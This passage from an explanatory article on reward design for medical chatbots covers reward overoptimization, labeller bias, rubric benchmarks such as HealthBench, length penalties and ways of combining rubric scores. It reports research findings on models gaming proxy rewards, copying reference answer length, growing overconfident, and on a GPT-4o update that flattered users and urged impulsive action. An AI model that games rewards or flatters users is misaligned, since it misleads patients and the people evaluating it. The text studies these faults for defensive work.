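| DPO | 14.0% | 36.2% | 16.5% |
| MMedPO | 27.0% | 33.4% | 25.1% |
| FIRE-MPO | 59.0% | 30.4% | 58.4% |

MMedPO gives clinically significant pairs more weight. FIRE-MPO, the researchers' own method, rewards only the words that differ between two answers, so it is unsurprising that it gives medical words the most reward. DPO rewards medical words less than the other two methods do, but the test never compares medical and non-medical words within one model, so the results don't establish that most of DPO's reward goes to non-medical words.

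The study found a clearer fault in how developers usually build medical preference pairs. Because expert labels are expensive, developers often label an existing reference answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. Reference answers tend to be shorter and more structured. Models trained by DPO on such pairs copied the length of the references and became better at ranking the pairs, but their medical accuracy did not improve.

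Giving both answers in a pair the same style, without changing the training objective, raised accuracy on SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, from 56.6% to between 62% and 64%. On a second set, VQA-RAD, accuracy rose from 57.4% to between 58% and 61%. Each pair still carried only one preference, so part of the problem was the choice of pairs rather than the format. The format may matter too, since the researchers' objective, which rewards individual words, reached 68.1% on SLAKE with their edited pairs, while DPO reached 64.3% with the same pairs. But their objective also uses altered images and a different drift penalty, which may explain some of the difference. All of this evidence comes from radiology.

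### Plotting the reward against an independent measure

Tests on edited answers can't cover everything the policy will write later, once it has learned to earn more reward. The team should therefore sample the policy's answers at regular intervals during training and score them with both the proxy reward and a measure not used in training, such as clinicians' ratings. If the proxy reward is misguiding the policy, the two scores will diverge over the course of training.

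Drawing such curves precisely takes more human ratings than most teams can afford. To avoid that cost, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. They optimised with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

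In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple formulas fit the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here α determines the initial improvement and β how soon it reverses (this is not the β of the drift penalty). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. The gold reward there is 1. Choosing from 60,000 answers would lower the gold reward to 0.66, although the chosen answer would have a higher proxy reward. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

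Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The drift penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold reward that a policy could reach at a given distance from the starting model, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's comparisons as the independent measure. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

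Labelling errors cannot explain the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because the gold model's labels were always right by its own standard. The pairwise format doesn't fully explain it either, because rewards built from rubrics can produce the same curve. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on health questions with rubric rewards. With their simplest rubrics, the model's results on HealthBench and in comparisons with another model peaked early and then fell sharply.

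Zhang and colleagues' analysis suggests that mistakes in ranking the best answers harm the trained model most, because optimisation makes high-scoring answers much more common. An audit should therefore include pairs of strong answers. GPT-4.1 wrote their initial rubrics and judged which answers were better. Yet scores from those rubrics matched its choices on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model and only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one, counting ties as errors.

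Correcting one fault can also create another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model using GRPO with a length penalty. The model's answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and fewer of its answers to open-ended factual questions were correct. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. A medical chatbot that shortened its answers by leaving out its doubts would be worse than one that wrote too much.

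Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that fixes a reward's problem from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the true reward of every answer is known. The difference appears only in the answers a policy writes after being optimised against the corrected reward. They recommend checking those answers for length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness, with at least two reference policies. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out that the problem had moved.

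### Errors that come from the labellers

A reward model can also go wrong by accurately reproducing flawed labels. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate answers from 1 to 5 and another to say whether each answer contained any of ten types of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall ratings most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect.

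The researchers then told language models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and compared the crowdworkers' verdicts with their own careful checks of 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. Each verdict was a yes or no about one named error, as in a rubric, so splitting the judgement into criteria did not prevent the mistake. Someone who doesn't know the right dose can't reliably say whether an answer gives it, however precise the question. The answers in this study were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, so the effect may be larger or smaller in medicine.

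Labellers may also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic preference dataset using 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer people had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

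Sharma and colleagues also wrote answers to users who stated one of 266 misconceptions, some of them from a podcast about health fads. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake did much better, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

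Adding a user's request for truthful answers to the reward model's input made it favour sycophantic answers less. In effect, the reward model then gave an overall score that took a stated criterion into account. Reinforcement learning had mixed effects on sycophancy in Claude 2. Some kinds increased, but the model was already sycophantic before this training began.

A later study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), questions how far human preferences are to blame and points out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. In the same Anthropic data, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries. The gap was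 often largest where agreement was appropriate.

The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. All three datasets record only which answer people chose, so the difference suggests that the choice of labellers and their instructions can matter more than the format.

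Rubrics can encourage sycophancy too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write rubrics for 20 values, and the rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". After training on rubrics that emphasised these values, a small model agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% after training on rubrics that favoured the opposite. The difference is small, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it.

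A team can trace a fault by rechecking the relevant training pairs. If the reward undervalues referrals, clinicians can relabel the pairs in which only one answer advises emergency care. If they agree with the original labels, the labels are probably not the cause, and the team can look for other problems, for example too few pairs or referrals that always come with longer answers. If they disagree, the team can ask the original labellers the narrower question of whether each answer is safe for a newborn. If the labellers answer correctly, that suggests they overlooked safety or gave it too little weight in the overall comparison, and separate criteria could help with both. If they answer incorrectly, they would fill in a rubric just as badly.

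### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said the update's changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

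A thumbs-up rates one answer instead of comparing two, but it is just as coarse as a pairwise preference. It also comes from the person who asked the question, often before they can know whether the answer was right. A parent reassured by answer A might well give it a thumbs-up that evening. Users may not notice the problem later either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased.

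OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. According to the news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, automated tests missed the problem, and the company had asked testers to focus on tone and style without telling them to look for sycophancy. Some testers still felt the model was slightly "off". OpenAI released the update after good results in A/B tests, which compare how users respond to the old and new versions. User approval was part of both the reward and the evidence for release, so the A/B tests were poorly suited to reveal that users were approving of the wrong things. Because the update combined several changes, the episode does not show how much harm the thumbs ratings would have done on their own.

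## Writing criteria and testing whether experts agree on them

A team that wants more from its labellers than a preference or a thumbs-up has to decide what they should record. Labellers could rate every answer on the same attributes, such as accuracy, safety and clarity. The team then doesn't have to write new criteria for each prompt, but a low safety score doesn't show what was unsafe. Labellers could also mark the errors in an answer and name the type of each one, which shows where the problem is. They could check answers against general rules, such as never recommending aspirin for a child. Such rules are easy to apply but don't describe a good answer to a particular question. A rubric written for each prompt does describe a good answer, but someone has to write thousands of rubrics.

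### Error labels compared with overall preferences

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of detailed labels with overall preferences. The researchers trained a small language model, T5-large, to answer factual questions from supplied passages. Crowdworkers marked three types of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases; sentences with false or unsupported facts; and information missing from the answer as a whole. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type. The language model received a relevance reward for each phrase and an accuracy reward for each sentence, not just a reward at the end. For comparison, the same workers also chose which answers were better overall, and were told to consider every error they could find but did not mark any.

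Workers took about six minutes per question to provide detailed labels by marking the errors in one answer, about the same time they took to provide preferences by comparing four answers with one another. Writing a good answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes.

The detailed labels were also easier to learn from. The reward model for completeness picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the one trained on overall preferences matched the workers' choices only 57.2% of the time. Workers examined answers to 200 test questions and found fewer errors of every type in those from the policy trained on error labels. Training on preferences also reduced factual errors, but it made the answers more repetitive and less relevant than before.

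Workers' overall preferences were less clear. They preferred the answer from the policy trained on error labels for 61 questions (30.5%) and the other policy's answer for 49 (24.5%), with ties on the rest. Chance could easily produce this difference.

The experiment changed both the type of label and where in the answer the policy received its reward. Another experiment in the paper isolates the second change by using only one criterion, toxicity. Scoring each sentence instead of the whole text cut the average toxicity of the worst of four outputs from 0.130 to 0.081, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the benefit of error labels may therefore come from showing the policy where the error is, which a rubric with one total per answer does not do.

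Wu and colleagues also found that the rewards counterbalanced one another. When they removed the reward for relevance, the answers became about 75% longer because the policy copied large parts of the passages. A list of criteria that rewards only content can also encourage long, copied answers.

### A rubric for the feverish baby

Each criterion needs an authoritative source, such as a clinical guideline, a physician's experience or a reference answer. For the prompt "My baby has a fever", a team could start from national guidance on fever in young children. Recording the source beside each criterion lets reviewers check it against that source and see which criteria to update when the guidance changes.

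There is no established number of criteria per case. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese test set of 2,500 medical cases with criteria written by physicians. In a pilot, short lists missed important content and long ones spread the score over minor details. Most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria, so the team chose 30 for every case, partly to make scores comparable between cases. All 30 count equally, so a vital safety check is worth only 3.3% of the score. The researchers acknowledge that equal weights do not reflect how serious each error is.

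Criteria should also be specific. For example, "names at least two danger signs that need emergency care" is better than "gives good safety advice", which leaves the judge to decide what good advice is. General criteria can also make models look better than they are. Across 11 models, answers in *ClinConsensus* met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the criteria on the clinical content of the case.

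Criteria can be too literal, however. An answer that tells parents to call a doctor now, whatever the baby's age, would fail the criterion "says that babies under three months need urgent care", although a newborn would be safe. A better criterion is whether a parent who followed the advice would get medical help for a six-week-old straight away.

Some criteria should describe what an answer must not contain. An answer about treating a child could meet every criterion for what to include but also recommend aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children. A rubric that only awards points cannot lower that answer's score. Model-written rubrics often have too few criteria for what to leave out.

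With illustrative weights, a rubric for the fever prompt might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent of a six-week-old who followed the advice would get medical help straight away | +10 | no | yes |
| Names at least two danger signs that need emergency care at any age | +8 | no | yes |
| Asks the baby's age or gives advice by age | +7 | no | yes |
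| Explains how to keep the baby comfortable | +2 | yes | no |
| Tells the parent to wait a day or more, with no exception for babies under three months | −10 | yes | no |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | no | no |

HealthBench uses weights from −10 to +10 in the same way. Its scoring formula, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets it out, is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j},$$

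where $w_j$ is the number of points for a criterion and $z_j$ is 1 if the criterion is true of the answer and 0 if it is not. The denominator counts only positive points, so a perfect answer scores 1 and a harmful one can score below zero. The positive points here add up to 27. Answer A, the long and warm one, gets (2 − 10)/27, or −0.30. Answer B gets 25/27, or 0.93.

Working through an example like this exposes faults in the rubric. An answer that tells every parent to wait misses the 10 points for urgent care and loses another 10, so the rubric counts one mistake twice. The team may want this double penalty, but they should choose it deliberately.

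People who did not write the rubric should then check it. In *ClinConsensus*, a second physician reviewed every case, and senior clinicians audited about a fifth of those that remained after screening. The researchers also had physicians answer 285 of the cases, and an independent group of physicians graded their answers. On average, the answers met only 10.2 of the 30 criteria. The physicians may have written brief answers or forgotten points, or the rubrics may include many points that a good answer can leave out. Asking the physicians why they omitted a point would help distinguish these explanations.

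### HealthBench and its consensus criteria

OpenAI published HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues) in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the criteria. Most of the 5,000 conversations are synthetic. The physicians listed situations that a health chatbot should handle, and a language model turned them into conversations. OpenAI filtered these for relevance and realism, and the physicians then wrote a rubric for each. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, and a language model, GPT-4.1, judges separately whether a response meets each one. The benchmark score is the average score over all conversations, and only this average is limited to the range from 0 to 1.

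Most criteria apply to a single conversation, so checking whether physicians agree on them is expensive. HealthBench therefore includes a subset of 3,671 conversations with 34 standard criteria. These criteria cover important behaviours, such as referring emergencies, and several physicians approved each one. The same criterion recurs in many conversations, so physicians' verdicts on it can be compared. OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians.

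*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed how often physicians disagreed when grading answers against criteria. Each case consisted of one conversation, one answer and one criterion, and was usually graded by two physicians. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who said "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree on about 35% of cases. The physicians' disagreement rate was only slightly more than a third lower than that.

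HealthBench reports agreement as a macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. The model judge therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, which is a low standard for a training signal. Several physicians had already approved the criteria used in this comparison, so agreement on the thousands of others could well be lower.

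### Where physicians disagree

In the analysis by Borgohain and Mariathas, 81.8% of the variation in verdicts depended on the particular case or was random. The criterion explained 15.8%. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4%, so strict and lenient graders are not the main reason for the disagreement, and replacing a few harsh ones would hardly reduce it. Criteria that called for a value judgement produced somewhat more disagreement than factual ones, but wording explained little of the disagreement.

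Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked relevant details or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% when the conversation was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Emergency referrals, the theme closest to the fever example, had a disagreement rate of 25.8%, the second highest of the seven themes.

The prompt "My baby has a fever" leaves out the baby's age, so one physician might require the answer to ask for it while another accepts advice for each age group. Adding the age would remove the disagreement, but the model needs to learn to handle prompts that leave it out. It is better to resolve the disagreement in the criterion, as the rubric above does by accepting either answer.

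Even so, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. No physician graded the same case twice, so we can't tell how much of the rest comes from individual physicians grading inconsistently. That share could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who read the same breast biopsy twice agreed with themselves only 53% of the time on cases of atypia, a borderline abnormality.

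*ClinConsensus* found somewhat better agreement. Two groups of physicians judged 82,500 answer-criterion pairs, and the agreement between them averaged a macro-F1 of 0.772 across 11 models. Zheng and colleagues found that answers with low agreement were often plausible overall but left emergency thresholds, limits on medication or follow-up plans implicit. A rubric can prevent some of these disagreements by stating whether an implied point counts.

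Clinicians can also disagree when they rate fixed attributes. *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that tested a rating scheme called OMNI. Fifteen clinicians rated 250 items, mostly AI outputs, on ten attributes such as accuracy, safety and empathy. Pairs of clinicians gave exactly the same score on a four-point scale between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen scores uniformly at random. Merging the scores into broader categories raised agreement to between 59.3% and 79.6%. Yes-or-no criteria also raise agreement, whatever is being graded, because graders have only two options. Higher raw agreement alone therefore doesn't show that a rubric captures medical quality better than a rating does.

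Before training, a team can have two physicians independently apply each criterion to the same 50 answers. If they disagree on 10, the true disagreement rate is probably between 11% and 33%, which is precise enough to identify the worst criteria but not to rank them all. The team should also count how often each verdict occurs. If 90% of answers meet a criterion, two graders who each mark 90% of answers as meeting it, chosen at random, would agree about 82% of the time. The answers that physicians disagree on are usually more informative than the disagreement rate, because they show where the criterion is unclear.

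### Why HealthBench Professional adjusts for length

A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI's successor benchmark, HealthBench Professional (2026), subtracts points for length. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes the benchmark as 525 tasks selected from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a chatbot, covering consultations, documentation and medical research. Just over a third of the tasks are deliberate attempts to make the model fail. Physicians' answers scored 43.7%, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1% and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0%.

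The adjustment, as the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives it, is

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - 0.0000294\,(\ell - 2000),$$

where s is the score from the rubric and ℓ is the length of the answer in characters. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, one of 3,000 loses 2.9 percentage points and one of 1,000 gains as much. *InclusionMed* (2026) specifies that the adjustment comes before the averaging.

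Adjusting for length can reverse a ranking. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* applies a steeper rate, 7.8 points per 1,000 characters, to HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6-sol's about 1,700. After the adjustment, KMed-31B scored 25.3 and GPT-5.6-sol scored 41.2. Without it, KMed-31B would have led by roughly 41.7 to 38.9.

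The length penalty can also reward omissions. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who work for the company that built the medical system MDIA, limited the length of its answers. The average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the adjusted score rose from 61.7% to 62.7%. The smaller penalty alone should have added 4.7 points, so the rubric score must have dropped by about 3.6 points, which suggests that the cuts removed some content the physicians had asked for. Cruz and Rey-Blanco object that the formula penalizes a contraindication or a reference as much as padding, and suggest that clinicians test how length relates to quality. A team that uses such a penalty in training should at least check which sentences disappear.

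### Criteria that three models agree on

Paying physicians to write a rubric for every training prompt is too expensive. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to make model-written criteria more reliable by requiring models to agree on them. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed 20 to 30 criteria per question. A fourth model removed mistakes and grouped criteria with the same meaning, and the researchers kept only those that all three of the first models had proposed. Each of the 5,166 prompts received a rubric with at most ten of these criteria, plus two general ones on factual correctness and appropriateness.

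For each of 17 questions, two medical experts rated eight consensus criteria and eight from a single generator, without knowing which were which. Each expert considered 99.3% of the consensus criteria clinically relevant, compared with 86.8% and 86.0% of the single-generator criteria. Nearly all the criteria in both sets were medically valid. The consensus criteria were slightly more likely to overlap or to combine several requirements, though these differences could be due to chance.

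The experts assessed only the criteria they were shown, so the study couldn't detect what the consensus had left out. If only one model lists a rare danger sign, the method discards it. The three models may also make the same mistake.

Zhu and colleagues also changed the verdicts, having their judge mark each point as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1). A yes-or-no judge treats an answer that omits the right dose the same as one that gives a wrong dose. The three-way verdict penalises errors without anyone having to predict them. The average can still hide an error, because two correct points and a wrong one give 1/3, the same as one correct point and two missing ones, although the wrong point may be dangerous.

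They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each version of the reward. The last version added a step for groups of answers whose rewards were all equal, in which a judge who could see the criteria compared the answers in pairs. The third column below is the average of the other five medical tests, most of them multiple-choice, calculated from the published results:

| Training reward | HealthBench Hard | Other medical tests | Instruction following |
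|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.3 | 53.9 | 87.3 |
| Criteria from one generator (three runs) | 23.6–26.0 | 52.2–54.0 | 80.6–82.8 |
| Consensus criteria, yes-or-no verdicts | 32.7 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| Consensus criteria, three-state verdicts | 36.4 | 54.5 | 44.4 |
| Three-state verdicts plus comparisons for ties | 39.0 | 54.3 | 74.7 |

Nearly all the improvement was on HealthBench Hard, which itself uses rubrics. Multiple-choice tests may miss what makes a written answer better, but the policy may also have learned to write the kind of answer that earns points on any rubric. Towards the end of training, the final version's answers to the training questions averaged about 4,500 tokens (pieces of words), probably more than 15,000 characters. At the rate of deduction in the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, an answer of only 7,000 characters would lose 39 points, the model's entire score on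 HealthBench Hard. Three-state verdicts shortened the answers from about 5,200 tokens to 4,700, as one would expect if the verdicts discourage unsupported additions.

The instruction-following results are a reason for caution about all these differences. The comparisons for ties affected only 90 of 15,456 groups of answers, yet the score rose by 30 points. Zhu and colleagues trained each version only once, so random variation between runs could explain much of that rise and some of the smaller differences.

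### Lessons from clinical examinations

Medical schools have argued for decades about whether to score separate criteria or overall performance. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which Harden and Gleeson introduced in 1979, students carry out a clinical task at each of a series of stations, often with an actor as the patient. An examiner either ticks items on a checklist or gives an overall rating.

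Checklists can reward thoroughness over expertise. In *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (Hodges et al., 1999), 14 medical students, 14 residents and 14 experienced family physicians interviewed simulated patients. The experienced physicians got the best overall ratings but the worst checklist scores. One explanation is that experts recognise a likely diagnosis early and skip questions that a novice would ask. This may also partly explain why physicians' own answers scored low in *ClinConsensus* and HealthBench Professional.

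Regehr and colleagues (1998) found that experts' overall ratings were more consistent across exam stations than checklist scores and better at separating levels of training. Having these experts complete a checklist as well did not improve their overall ratings. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* also found that the checklist was the least reliable of three formats. Overall ratings in that study correlated at 0.85 with a nine-item scale of competencies but only 0.19 with the checklist.

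Other results favour checklists. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, 45 physicians performed a heart ultrasound. The checklist and the overall rating both distinguished levels of expertise, but the checklist scores were more reliable. Its items used a five-point scale instead of yes or no, which may have helped. The checklist also showed trainees which parts of the examination they had done badly, whereas the overall rating gave them only a total. In a systematic review of simulation-based assessment, Ilgen and colleagues (2015) found that two raters agreed about equally well with either format, but overall ratings were more consistent across stations. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* notes that overall ratings can be subjective and biased.

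The case for checklists is stronger in training a chatbot than in examining doctors. Overall ratings did well when experts gave them, but no expert can rate every answer during training. An experienced doctor who skips a question can return to it if the patient gets worse, but a parent may read one answer and close the app. The team wants thoroughness on the few points that decide whether a sick newborn gets help.

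The risk comes from the many lesser items. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* concludes that no format is best for every examination, and that checklist items should be relevant, evidence-based and able to separate good performance from bad. A team can test its rubric before training by having experienced clinicians rank a few dozen answers without seeing it. The set should include short answers that contain everything essential and long ones with many correct but inessential details. If the rubric ranks the long answers first and the clinicians do not, the team should remove or reduce the weight of items that good clinicians leave out on purpose.

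## Combining the verdicts on many criteria into one reward

A judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, but the training algorithm needs a single reward for each answer. The rule for combining the verdicts determines which failures an answer can offset by doing well on other criteria. The usual rule is the weighted sum, $R_{\text{sum}}$, that HealthBench uses for scoring. It adds the weights $w_j$ of the criteria that are true of the answer ($z_j = 1$) and divides by the total positive weight.

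### When eight minor points outweigh a referral

Suppose the rubric for the feverish baby has ten criteria. Advising urgent care for a baby under three months has a weight of 3 and the other nine criteria have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 12. Answer C advises urgent care and meets four of the other criteria, so it scores 7/12, or 0.58. Answer D doesn't advise urgent care but meets eight of the others, so it scores 8/12, or 0.67. If the policy writes both answers, training favours D because the lower-weighted criteria it meets make up for the missing advice, an effect called compensation.

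Giving the referral a heavier weight can prevent this. A weight above 4 puts C ahead of D, and a weight above 9 puts every answer with the referral ahead of every answer without it. In a rubric with 30 other criteria of weight 1, the referral would need a weight above 30 to guarantee the same ordering. Developers usually choose from a much narrower range. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, so two important criteria or four optional ones outweigh an essential one.

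A criterion's influence also depends on how well the judge can tell whether an answer meets it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's "reward gain" as the judge's average score for answers that meet the criterion minus its average score for answers that don't. The criterion's effective weight is its stated weight multiplied by this gain. Suppose a criterion with a stated weight of 3 requires a clear referral, and the judge passes 90% of answers that contain one but also 60% of those that only hint at one. The gain is 0.3, so the effective weight is 0.9. A criterion such as "mentions fluids", with a stated weight of 1 and a gain of 0.9, has the same effective weight.

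With Mistral-7B as judge, the gain for yes-or-no verdicts averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.37 across criteria. When Fan and colleagues rescaled the judge's graded scores to give every criterion the same gain, the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors. They instead limit how much any one criterion can separate two answers. A team that finds a low gain for the referral criterion would probably do better to reword it than to raise its weight.

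### Vetoes and large penalties

The most direct remedy for compensation is a veto, which sets the reward to zero if an essential criterion fails. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used one to train a model that answers questions about images. They multiplied the weighted sum by 0 if the answer failed any essential criterion or only partly met two of them, and by 1 otherwise. Under this rule, C's reward stays at 0.58 and D's becomes 0.

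On average over 15 benchmarks, their full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training on final answers alone. But it also changed how the judge checked each criterion and how the scores were scaled, so the results don't isolate the effect of the veto.

Setting the reward to zero erases every difference among the answers that fail. An answer that lacks only the referral earns the same as a useless one. A large penalty keeps those differences. In their medical system, Geng and colleagues use

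$$R = \mathrm{clip}(S_1 + \alpha S_2,\; 0,\; 1+\beta) - \lambda S_3.$$

$S_1$ is the weighted share of the main criteria met, $S_2$ counts bonus points for qualities such as empathy, and $S_3$ counts safety violations. The clip keeps the positive part between 0 and $1+\beta$, where β is again different from the one in the drift penalty. The penalty $\lambda$ is at least $1+\beta$, so a single violation subtracts at least as much as the rest of the answer can add. If β is 0.2, λ is 1.2, and a missing referral counts as a violation, D scores 0.67 − 1.2, or −0.53. D still scores higher than a worse answer that also lacks the referral.

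Neither a penalty nor a veto can train the policy to do something it never does, because GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group of answers. If every answer lacks the referral, the rewards under a penalty differ only on the less important criteria, and a veto gives them all the same reward.

A penalty that no single answer can offset may still be worth incurring on average. Suppose the policy picks up a habit, such as a long section on home care, that adds 0.10 to the reward of every answer but crowds out the referral in 5% of them. With a penalty of 1.2, the habit changes the average reward by

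$$0.10 - 0.05 \times 1.2 = +0.04,$$

so training reinforces it. The habit would become unprofitable only if it caused violations in more than 8.3% of answers. At a rate of 5%, the penalty would have to exceed 2, and at one answer in a thousand it would have to exceed 100.

GRPO weakens even a penalty that large, because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. In a group of eight, an answer's normalized reward cannot fall below −√7 (about −2.65), however large the penalty. Suppose four of the eight answers have the habit and all eight are otherwise equally good. In 81% of such groups, none of the four commits a violation, and each gets a normalized reward of +1. Averaged over all such groups, an answer with the habit gets about +0.76 if the penalty is 1.2 and +0.74 if it is 1,000.

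Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would let a larger penalty work as intended. Whatever the algorithm, the team should track how often the policy's answers contain each violation, because the average reward can rise even as violations become more frequent.

### Groups of criteria that must all hold

A less drastic approach is to put related criteria into groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. If $W_k$ is the total weight of the criteria in group $k$, the reward is

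$$R_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} z_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

The product is 1 if every criterion in the group holds and 0 otherwise. For a criterion that describes something to avoid, $z_i$ is 1 if the answer avoids it.

Suppose the team puts the referral together with the danger signs and the advice by age, for a group weight of 5. Four criteria about comfort form a group of weight 4, and three about clear communication a group of weight 3. If C meets both of the other criteria in the referral's group, it earns 5/12, or 0.42. It gets no credit for the two further criteria it meets, because they don't complete a group. D loses the referral's group, and its score depends on which other criterion it fails:

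| Rule | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Zero if the referral is missing | 0.58 | 0 |
| Weighted sum minus 1.2 if the referral is missing | 0.58 | −0.53 |
| Groups, if D also fails a comfort criterion | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Groups, if D also omits the danger signs | 0.42 | 0.58 |

In the last row, D wins because both of its mistakes are in the same group. It already loses all of that group's points for the missing referral, so omitting the danger signs as well doesn't lower its score further. With grouping, an answer can't make up for a missed criterion with points from the same group, but it still can with points from other groups. To guarantee that an answer with the whole referral group beats one without it, the team has to give that group more than half the total weight.

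Grouping also changes how much reward the policy gains from each improvement. Under a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward, however hard the criterion is to meet. If a correct judgement of urgency and a reminder about fluids have equal weights, they add the same amount, although the model can produce the reminder almost every time without any clinical reasoning. The reward therefore gives the policy no incentive to improve on the harder criterion first.

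In a group, a criterion pays only when the rest of the group holds. If $p_i$ is the probability that an answer meets criterion $i$, and the criteria are independent, then

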